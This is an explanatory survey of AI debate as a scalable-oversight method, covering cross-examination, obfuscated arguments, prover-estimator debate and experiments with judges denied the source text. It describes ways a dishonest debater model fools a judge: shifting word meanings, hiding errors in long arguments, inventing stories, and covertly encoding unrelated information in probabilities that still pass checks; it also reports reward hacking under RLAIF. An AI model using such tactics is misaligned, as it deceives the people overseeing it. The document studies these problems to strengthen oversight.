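Alice writes the value of each gate once, and every later gate uses the same 0 or 1, but the meaning of a word can change during a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about one lemma in a mathematical proof of several thousand pages. The debaters narrow it down to a short inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", which a judge can check by its form without knowing what either term means. The inference holds only if both terms keep their meanings throughout, and a judge who can follow only three statements at a time, in a debate of 100, may not notice if a meaning changes.

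Experiments with people showed that debaters can exploit this. In 2019, Barnes and others at OpenAI had people who understood physics debate tricky physics questions in front of judges who knew much less. In free discussion, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and draw attention away from the weak parts of an argument. The team therefore made debaters state separate subclaims, focused each round on one disputed subclaim, and had the judge decide the last and narrowest dispute. This stopped debaters from changing the subject but not from changing what their words meant.

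Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this with the subclaims that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges either subclaim, she lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. Each subclaim is true on a reasonable reading of "between", and three plus two is five, but Alice has counted the number 5 twice.

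A judge who sees only the dispute about the range from 5 to 10 has no good reason to reject Alice's answer. Seeing how she used "between" in the other subclaim would change the verdict. Such a shift in meaning is harder to spot when the subject is unfamiliar. In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not show that the total displacement increases. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but no increase occurs.

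If only one word were ambiguous, Bob could ask Alice what she means. In the physics debates, however, debaters sometimes had only 250 characters to describe a concept, which could be too few for an exact explanation. The judge also could not punish ambiguity itself, because honest debaters were ambiguous too. Bob's main difficulty is that he has to choose which subclaim to challenge before he knows which meaning Alice will choose in reply.

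This difficulty becomes much worse when an exact description is too long for the judge to read. If a computation's memory holds more data than the whole debate transcript, Alice can describe its state at the start, midpoint and end only loosely. Many exact midpoints might be consistent with the first half, and many others with the second half, but none with both. Bob can then be sure that Alice is wrong without being able to say which half contains the error. The ordinary protocol for PSPACE avoids this because each state is short enough to write out in full.

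### Questioning a copy that has not seen the later argument

The OpenAI team's remedy was cross-examination, in which Bob questions an earlier copy of Alice. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same word for pointing to a faulty gate.) The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and Bob can later ask Alice's copy what a term meant. The copy was saved before Bob chose which subclaim to challenge, so it cannot adapt its answer to the challenge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the replies that a debater quotes.

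In the debate about primes, Bob asks a copy of Alice which range 5 belongs to. If the copy says both, he can challenge the addition, because it counts 5 twice. If it says only the lower range, the upper range contains only 7. If it says only the upper range, the lower range contains only 2 and 3. Bob can also ask several copies, and if they disagree, he can show the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination would also help with the bridge report, where page 3 defines heavy vehicles as those over 40 tonnes. Suppose Alice argues that the inspectors want heavy vehicles kept off the bridge, including the council's 20-tonne lorries. Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "heavy vehicles" includes anything under 40 tonnes. If the copy says yes, Bob reveals page 3. If it says no, the rule does not apply to the council's lorries. The judge needs only one quoted reply and perhaps one page, but Bob must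 have read the report to know what to ask.

In this method, a debater's answer is useful because context is withheld from it, much as separate contexts protected the model from misleading hints in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. Irving and colleagues had also found, in a small test with handwritten digits, that a liar wins more often when it can adapt. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of games when the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar.

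In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Alice has to answer as if she had written down every intermediate state at the start, even if the record would be far too long for the judge to read. Bob can ask copies of Alice about individual bits of this record. He can then either quote two replies that conflict or, if the replies are consistent, find the step where the record goes wrong.

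This assumes that Bob can predict how copies of Alice will answer. The team hoped that using two copies of one model would make this possible, but each copy might focus on its own side of the argument and know little about the other's. Alice may also try to give answers that her copies can match but Bob cannot predict, and the team suspected that the game then has no stable best strategy. She could also be evasive, for example by rejecting every definition Bob offers. Bob can then quote the refusal if she later relies on the term, but the judge has to recognise the evasion.

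The experiments could only approximate the method, because nobody can save a copy of a person. In one version, if an answer surprised the opponent, the players went back to where the disputed term first appeared, settled its meaning and replayed the debate. This relied on the players' good faith, since a losing player could keep sending the debate back. The team thought cross-examination helped, but based this on its practice debates, not a statistical comparison.

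Copies also help when a computation involves chance. A dishonest Alice could pick the chance events herself, so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The 2024 protocol prevents this by having her state only the probability of each event. Independent copies of both debaters then supply random numbers that together decide whether the event happens. If Bob thinks a probability is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge checks only that probability.

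Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that Alice can still use this protocol to pass on information unrelated to the question. Because the judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, Alice can make each one slightly too high if some unrelated statement is true and slightly too low if it is false. Every probability can pass its check and the verdict can be right, yet the probabilities together can contain information about that statement, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose comparing probabilities across several rounds to detect this pattern, which gives the judge more work.

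## When the opponent cannot find the false step

Bob can expose a false argument by pointing to one bad step only if he knows which step is bad. In the physics debates at OpenAI, the dishonest debater often argued in a way that left nobody knowing which step that was. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort, even when both know that the conclusion is wrong.

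### One error in 1,000 steps

Suppose a council asks whether its bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. Alice says yes and presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, each estimating the load on one part of the bridge. One estimate is far too low, which makes the conclusion wrong, but Alice doesn't know which one. Bob has studied hundreds of similar bridges and is sure this one is too weak. But he can't explain that judgement to a layperson, and rechecking a single step properly would take him a day.

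If one of Alice's 1,000 steps is false and Bob can only guess which, the step he picks for the judge to check will be sound 999 times in 1,000. If every step is right, it will always be sound. A judge who starts out thinking that Alice is as likely to be right as wrong should therefore raise the probability that she is right from 50 to 50.025 per cent after seeing one sound step. Seeing 100 different sound steps would raise it to about 53 per cent, and it would take 948 to reach 95 per cent.

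In the debate about the book with 100 chapters, one page was enough because Bob knew which chapter to name. Here Bob doesn't know which step is false, so the judge can't use his choice to find it. Giving the judge more context wouldn't help either, because the debaters have read everything and still can't find the error.

The judge also sees almost the same exchange when Alice is right, because a dishonest Bob can claim that one of her 1,000 sound steps must be wrong and that he can't tell which.

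### How to build such an argument

Barnes and Christiano show how Alice can hide an error from herself as well as from Bob. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

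She can then split each of the two again. To defend a statement S, she picks a new uncertain statement B and claims both "if B, then S" and "if that conditional is true, then S". Both claims hold if S is true, and exactly one fails if S is false. After ten rounds of splitting, one of the 1,024 statements is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

A more concrete example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought this particular argument might not fool a judge, since an error in the proof that the test works should be much easier to find than a factor.

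Flaws in the physics arguments were harder to find. The team could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question it had studied, and honest arguments looked much like the obfuscated ones. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 statements each when they were less than half finished. The largest disagreement over any final statement was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent, so the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater. The evidence comes from a small group's own debates, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

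Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument that is short enough for random checks to find a single error, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. Researchers have tried both approaches in later protocols.

### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob predicts how a person would judge each step and points to one that fails. He can always find a bad step because each is easy to check on its own. In their 2024 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for an argument with T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. The method is called doubly efficient because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge.

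One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob disputes the prediction, a group of people assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long review. The proof therefore assumes that a small change in the probabilities of the human answers changes the probability of the final result by less than K times as much. The number of human judgements grows with K², and even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

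The main drawback is the length of the argument. A programmer would have to document every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a model may also solve a problem quickly with shortcuts learned from its training data, while a version that people could check might be as long as the data.

Suppose a model, Alice, has an argument of 1,000 steps that only another model can judge, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. Alice could instead write the short version and expand only the step that her opponent, Bob, disputes, which takes about 2,000 steps. But if neither of them knows which of the 1,000 short steps is wrong, Bob has to ask for all the expansions, so Alice has to write about a million steps after all.

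*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores whether Bob could expose Alice's ignorance instead. He multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Since he knows the answer, he can catch her if she bluffs. The test fails if Alice can tell his questions from the real ones and admits ignorance only when he is testing her. For some problems, it is also too hard to make up questions with known answers.

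### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2025) describes a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true and which ones are likely to be true or false together. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits it further. When the splitting ends, a human judges the last claim.

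Alice earns more the larger Bob's error is, as long as she gets its direction right. She can also earn points along the way if his estimates for the subclaims don't fit his earlier estimate for the claim they support.

In the bridge debate, Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. This implies that the conclusion is false, but it gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. Alice doesn't know where the error is, so she will probably pick a correct step, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

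But Bob could make the same estimates for a flawless calculation. He would then be almost right about every step but completely wrong about the conclusion, so an honest Alice would gain little by challenging him. To rule this out, the protocol requires arguments to be stable. In a ρ-stable argument, if each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε, however the errors are distributed. The bridge calculation is only 1,000-stable, because a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

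The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim, which caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the original researchers for the corrected July 2026 version.

Unstable dishonest arguments still lose on average, but so do unstable honest ones. Barnes raised this in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version. She did not think the protocol solved the original examples. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same.

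The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any one of them. The bound on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10^89 for 99. The proof constructs Bob's estimates by repeatedly comparing them with the right answers, which nobody would have in practice. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training has to produce him some other way. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long-context tasks with checkable answers. They report problems with the incentives even though the rewards closely followed the theory.

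### Objecting that a claim is too sensitive

Li and colleagues simplified the game in 2026. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob can then object that her conclusion depends too much on a few of these answers, or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. If he picks one, Alice has to split it in the same way, and the game continues until a human judges the last claim.

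In their example, a statistical assumption needs the support of most published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, no more than 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a paper that doesn't support the assumption.

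If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one false entry among them could have changed the result. A random pick would find it only one time in 50. Bob can object that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately, even if all 50 papers support the assumption.

| Papers that Alice says support the assumption (of 99) | Fewest false entries if her conclusion is wrong | Chance that a random pick finds one (%) | ρ |
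|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0 | 50 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, a measure from query complexity that turns out to be the same as the stability number in prover-estimator debate. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed at once, would reverse the conclusion. When Alice counts 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ:

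ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B

With 66 papers, the best choice is a weight of 1/17 each, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

Bob also uses the weights to choose a subclaim, picking subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He can calculate the weights from Alice's answers and the rule for combining them, without reading any of the papers.

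A certificate for the majority would take 50 papers, no matter how many Alice counted. Random choice needs far fewer papers when the margin is wide, because it allows some chance of missing the error and uses repeated attempts to reduce that chance.

Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim herself and find at least one way to split the claim that keeps ρ within the agreed limit. If she tries the RSA-2048 trick, dividing the possible factors into 99 ranges, one wrong answer is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ is 99 and Bob can object. But he can also object to an honest proof whose 99 steps must all hold.

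### What repeated splitting costs

Whether a paper supports the assumption may depend on subclaims, and those on further subclaims. If every claim has 99 subclaims and there are three levels of splitting, a human would have to answer 99³ = 970,299 questions to check the complete argument.

Bob follows only one path through this tree. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, he has at least a one-in-four chance of staying on a false claim each time, so after three levels he reaches a false final claim with probability at least 1/4³, or one in 64. For d levels this probability is at least 1/ρ^d, so the number of debates needed grows in proportion to ρ^d, not q^d. When ρ is 4 and d is 3, the debaters would have to run the debate 191 times, with one human judgement at the end of each, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false claim.

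Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better. A checker who may be wrong with probability ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements, where d is the number of levels. If ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels, a checker who is right at least 95 per cent of the time needs at least 58 judgements, even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the entire tree. These judgements include Bob's own predictions of what a human would say. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one judgement from the real judge, but Bob may have to work through all 970,299 questions to choose it.

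The proof of this minimum uses a hypothetical second set of human answers that differs from the real one on only a few questions but reverses the conclusion. A checker who asks too few questions will probably miss all of these, and so can't tell which set is real.

This argument assumes that human judgement is a black box. The checker can ask a question and receive an answer but knows nothing about how the human reaches it, and no two final questions are the same. If the answers followed a known pattern, a few could reveal the rest. *How to Avoid Debate* gives protocols in which the checker would need only one human answer, even without a second debater, if human answers followed a low-degree polynomial (a simple kind of algebraic formula). Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods could work for human judgement, because they would require something like reading its source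 code.

### Few judgements, each with its own context

A small number of judgements can still involve a lot of reading. Li and colleagues' definitions allow every subquestion to be as long as the original question. If the original question and each final question include the 300-page bridge report, 191 judgements mean up to 57,300 pages of reading. Real subquestions may be much shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. In the debate about gates, by contrast, the judge had to read at most 23 bits, because each gate had a fixed form.

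The theory also assumes that every subquestion has a right answer on its own. "Does this paper support the assumption?" has no right answer until Alice specifies which assumption she means and what counts as support. She has to include that context in each subquestion, and someone has to check that it is complete.

Missing context can make an honest Alice lose. The protocol treats the human answer as correct by definition, so she loses if even one of her final claims is rejected. If judges wrongly reject 1 per cent of sound final claims because something in the question is unclear, Alice has only about a 15 per cent chance of winning all 191 debates. Allowing a few rejections would help her, but a false claim may also lose in as few as one debate in 64, or 1.6 per cent, and distinguishing that rate from 1 per cent would take many more debates. In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open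 whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

### Which real arguments are stable enough

Stability depends heavily on the form of a claim, as the claims about a 1,000-page document show. The claim that some page says X has a ρ of 1 if it is true, because Alice can point to that page and the rest don't matter. The claim that most pages say X has a ρ of 3.5 if 700 pages say it, but 501 if only 501 do. The claim that no page says X has a ρ of 1,000, as does any claim about whether the number of pages that say X is even.

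Claims that a program has no security hole are therefore among the least stable, as are long mathematical proofs in which every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope in their 2026 paper that such claims can be separated from those based on noisy evidence, such as most scientific findings. Debaters would then have to prove mathematical subclaims formally, so that a program such as Lean could check the proofs, and would debate only the rest. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses what people wanted to know.

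Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. To defend a change to a program, she might supply enough reliable tests that her case doesn't depend on any single one. Brown-Cohen and Irving argued in 2025, before the correction to the theorem, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the answer. But it can be hard to tell whether evidence is independent. If 66 papers rely on the same flawed dataset, one mistake makes all of them wrong. Bob would expose the error by picking any of the papers, but only if the final question included enough context for the judge to recognise the flaw.

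Nobody has measured how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. Debate may still be useful in training where these guarantees don't apply. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained language models on mathematics tasks with rewards from a judge model. When the team trained a single model directly on those rewards, the rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem.

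## Debate experiments with judges who cannot read the source

The theory of debate assumes that both debaters play well and that the judge rules correctly on the final dispute. Researchers usually test how real debaters and judges perform by hiding a text from the judge. Two debaters read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it, while the judge reads only their arguments and the passages they quote.

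To interpret the debate judge's accuracy, we need to compare it with that of a judge who sees only the question and that of a judge who reads the whole text. The gap between the debate judge and the judge who reads the whole text is the accuracy still lost by withholding the text.

### What a missing source costs without a debate

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much accuracy language models lose without the source when they check other models' answers on their own. They used three judges, the most expensive costing at least ten times as much as the cheapest, and changed only what the judges could see. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims, each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The judges scored 56.5 to 58.7 per cent without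 the source and 77.5 to 79.5 per cent with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by almost 19 points.

In one example, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and replies that they do not contain enough information to answer. A judge who saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs, because it reads like a careful refusal to guess. When the same judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range per square foot. The reply was a claim that information was missing, so one passage was enough to refute it.

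With only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source, the judge still found 98 per cent as many errors as with all of it. But in a debate, debaters who are trying to win choose which parts the judge sees.

Debate researchers still hide texts from judges. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two models read a story and debate it, and a third judges the transcript. Two experiments from 2026 hid no text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and relied on its greater ability instead. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison, with a hidden text and both baselines, using 2026 models. The detailed figures come from 2022 to 2024, when models were much weaker.

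### Early debates in which only the quotations helped

The first of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), limited the judges' reading time instead of hiding the story. Professional writers read stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions. Each writer argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters and added one to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the material, including the story.

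These judges chose the right answer 62.5 to 70.2 per cent of the time with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72.3 and 74.0 per cent, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 67.7 and 71.7 per cent.

The debaters had not responded to each other's arguments, so the team next added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. With the story and the quotations, they answered correctly 74.8 per cent of the time and incorrectly 17.5 per cent of the time. With arguments and rebuttals as well, the figures were 72.2 and 20.7 per cent. The judges did slightly worse with debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

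### Hiding the whole story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested judges who could not read the story being debated. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debating team, to act as debaters and judges. The stories came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged 27,700 characters. They were science fiction, so judges could not rely on what they already knew. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations verified by the software. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

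For comparison, the team used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and tested both people and models as judges. Their debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. A program marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the story.

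The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were correct. The results with human debaters and with GPT-4 come from Michael and colleagues, and those with GPT-4-Turbo come from Khan and colleagues.

| Debaters or adviser | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | about 50 | 74 | 84 | about 92.5 |
| GPT-4 | People | about 50 | 80 | 78 | about 92.5 |
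| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

The language-model judge scored about 44 points lower without the story than with it. Debate recovered about 28 of those points, leaving a gap of 17. With human debaters and judges, the remaining gap was 8.5 points.

It is harder to tell how much accuracy Khan and colleagues' human judges lost by not reading the text. The one-point gap compares them with other people, who scored 89 per cent on a broader set of difficult questions with the text in front of them. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so they expected their own judges to score above 89 per cent with the text. The 60 per cent for judges without help also comes from a separate experiment, with 24 questions. In the 2023 study, the 50 per cent is the rate for guessing,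 and the 92.5 per cent is an estimate based on how often debaters thought the official answer was debatable or wrong.

A judge can make fewer errors by declining to rule on doubtful cases. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts in which the human judge was less than 75 per cent confident, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 per cent of those.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the result extends beyond QuALITY. It added yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and difficult science questions for which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged. All four judges did best when they read the text themselves. Three did better with a debate than with consultancy or no help, while the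 weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than without one. Debate is therefore a poor substitute for reading the source when the judge is able to read it, even if the judge is fairly weak.

The judges in all these experiments saw little of the source but read the whole argument. In an average debate between people, the judge read roughly 3,600 characters of argument and quotation, about an eighth of the length of the story. Irving and colleagues had proposed a much narrower task, in which the judge rules only on the last disputed point, and Ought's judges of film reviews also saw only one step each. A judge with the full transcript can notice that a debater has dodged a question or changed the meaning of a word, so the accuracy figures do not carry over to a judge who sees a single step.

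### Criticism or quotations

Debate could help a judge because the debaters criticise each other and because their quotations reveal part of the hidden text. A comparison with an unaided judge does not separate these effects, since the unaided judge also has less information. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls that baseline weak for this reason.

Consultancy helps to separate the two explanations, because an adviser can quote the story too. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers revealed 5.8 per cent of the story on average, while pairs of debaters revealed 3.5 per cent. Judges were still ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, so the amount of text they saw cannot explain the gain.

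The text that judges saw can explain many of their wrong verdicts in consultancies. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues found the same in 74 per cent of theirs. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none cannot tell whether the adviser is hiding it or none exists. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can settle this by quoting the evidence.

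An opponent may therefore help more by finding passages than by arguing about them. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge by letting debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because the debater with the wrong answer could then explain away passages that counted against that answer. In a survey of 16 human judges, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

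Extra rounds of argument did little to help language-model judges. Khan and colleagues got the best accuracy after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In the first round, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's argument. A format called double consultancy also gives the judge a case for each answer but no rebuttals, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it was the strongest baseline in a study of models trained to debate.

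Rebuttal may matter more to human judges. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8 per cent, the judge had changed sides and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Both figures come from a small number of cases, and the team did not test what would have happened if the judges had waited.

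Voting results also suggest that debate changes which evidence reaches the judge. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debate several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by four points. For consultancies, it fell by up to half a point. This fits the earlier result that a larger panel cannot correct a mistake that all its members share, because after a consultancy every vote is based on passages that one side chose.

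### Better debaters and better advisers

Judges were more accurate with more skilful debaters but less accurate with more skilful advisers. When people replaced GPT-4 as the experts, accuracy rose from 78 to 84 per cent in debate and fell from 80 to 74 per cent in consultancy. As an adviser, GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it argued for the right one (74 per cent). Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

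Khan and colleagues also found that judges reached more accurate verdicts when models were made more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller improvement with stronger debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a 2024 experiment on QuALITY in which training models to debate copies of themselves improved judge accuracy by about 4 per cent.

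Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, however, because the experimenters make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose a side. On the tasks with a hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro then chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, and judges were more accurate with this adviser than in debates where one debater could choose its side. But they mostly followed the adviser, and it convinced them about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. In the debates, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Which method is better depends on whether the judge's job is to get the most answers right or to catch an expert's mistakes.

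### Why the early debates seemed to fail

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their debates helped when the earlier ones had not. Their judges could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. The debates could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied risked being caught. The judges could also ask questions.

Later results count against the last two. Khan and colleagues fixed the length of debates at three rounds, and their human judges were exactly as accurate without questions as with them. Several rounds may still help people, but debates evidently did not need to be open-ended.

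The more convincing explanation is that the judges had different access to the story and the teams made different comparisons. In the 2022 experiments, judges who saw no arguments could still read the quotations from both sides and, for a limited time, the story, so Parrish and colleagues were testing whether arguments add anything to quotations. The later teams tested whether arguments and quotations together are better than nothing, or better than one adviser. When Khan and colleagues compared quotations with and without arguments, the arguments made their language-model judge less accurate, as they had seemed to do for people in 2022. The results agree more than the titles of the papers suggest, though the experiments used different judges, writers and questions.

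### When there is nothing to quote

With the quotation checker, a debater cannot invent evidence without the judge finding out. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not tell. The lower accuracy with arguments alone is the nearest measurement of this problem. Some language-model judges believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

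A verified quotation can still mislead, because the program only confirms that the words occur in the text. In the bridge report example, it would verify the sentence about heavy vehicles, but the judge would learn of the three-week limit only if the opponent quoted it. Some answers also aren't supported by any single passage. Of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, 26 per cent involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14 per cent involved an answer that the story only implied. The most common problem, in 67 per cent, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which a better debater could fix.

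Kenton and colleagues also ran debates on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nobody had a text to quote. Debate slightly helped GPT-3.5 as a judge and did not clearly help Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, judged worse with a debate than without one. These judges saw the same question as the debaters, so the results concern a lack of skill rather than a lack of context. In 11 of 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged, its own faulty logic caused the error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

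Debate may compensate less well for a weak language model's lack of skill than for its lack of access to the source, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* implies. Training can change this, though. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where again no text was hidden from the judge, a deliberately weakened judge gained from each extra turn of debate, and with one more rebuttal it led to almost the same accuracy as the standard judge.

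Neither kind of experiment covers the hardest case, in which the debaters know something the judge doesn't and have no text to quote as evidence. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, built up from thousands of cases. Where other evidence exists, debaters may be able to replace quotations with something else the judge can trust. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) has debaters link each piece of evidence to a web page. Debaters could also run a program they disagree about, or refer to experimental results in a debate about physics. In the bridge dispute, a debater can quote the inspectors' report, but if an inspector noticed something and never wrote it down, the council has only the debater's word for it.

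## Faults that appear only when the parts are seen together

In the debates about hidden stories, one quoted passage was often enough to correct a mistaken judge. Some mistakes can't be shown by quoting one passage, because every part is sound and the fault lies in how the parts fit together. If a council sent each chapter of its bridge report to a different checker, every chapter could pass and the report could still be misleading.

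| Fault | Example in a bridge report | What the checker of one chapter would also need |
|---|---|---|
| A definition shifts between parts | Chapter 1 defines heavy vehicles as those over 40 tonnes, and chapter 9 counts everything over 7.5 tonnes | The definition in the other chapter |
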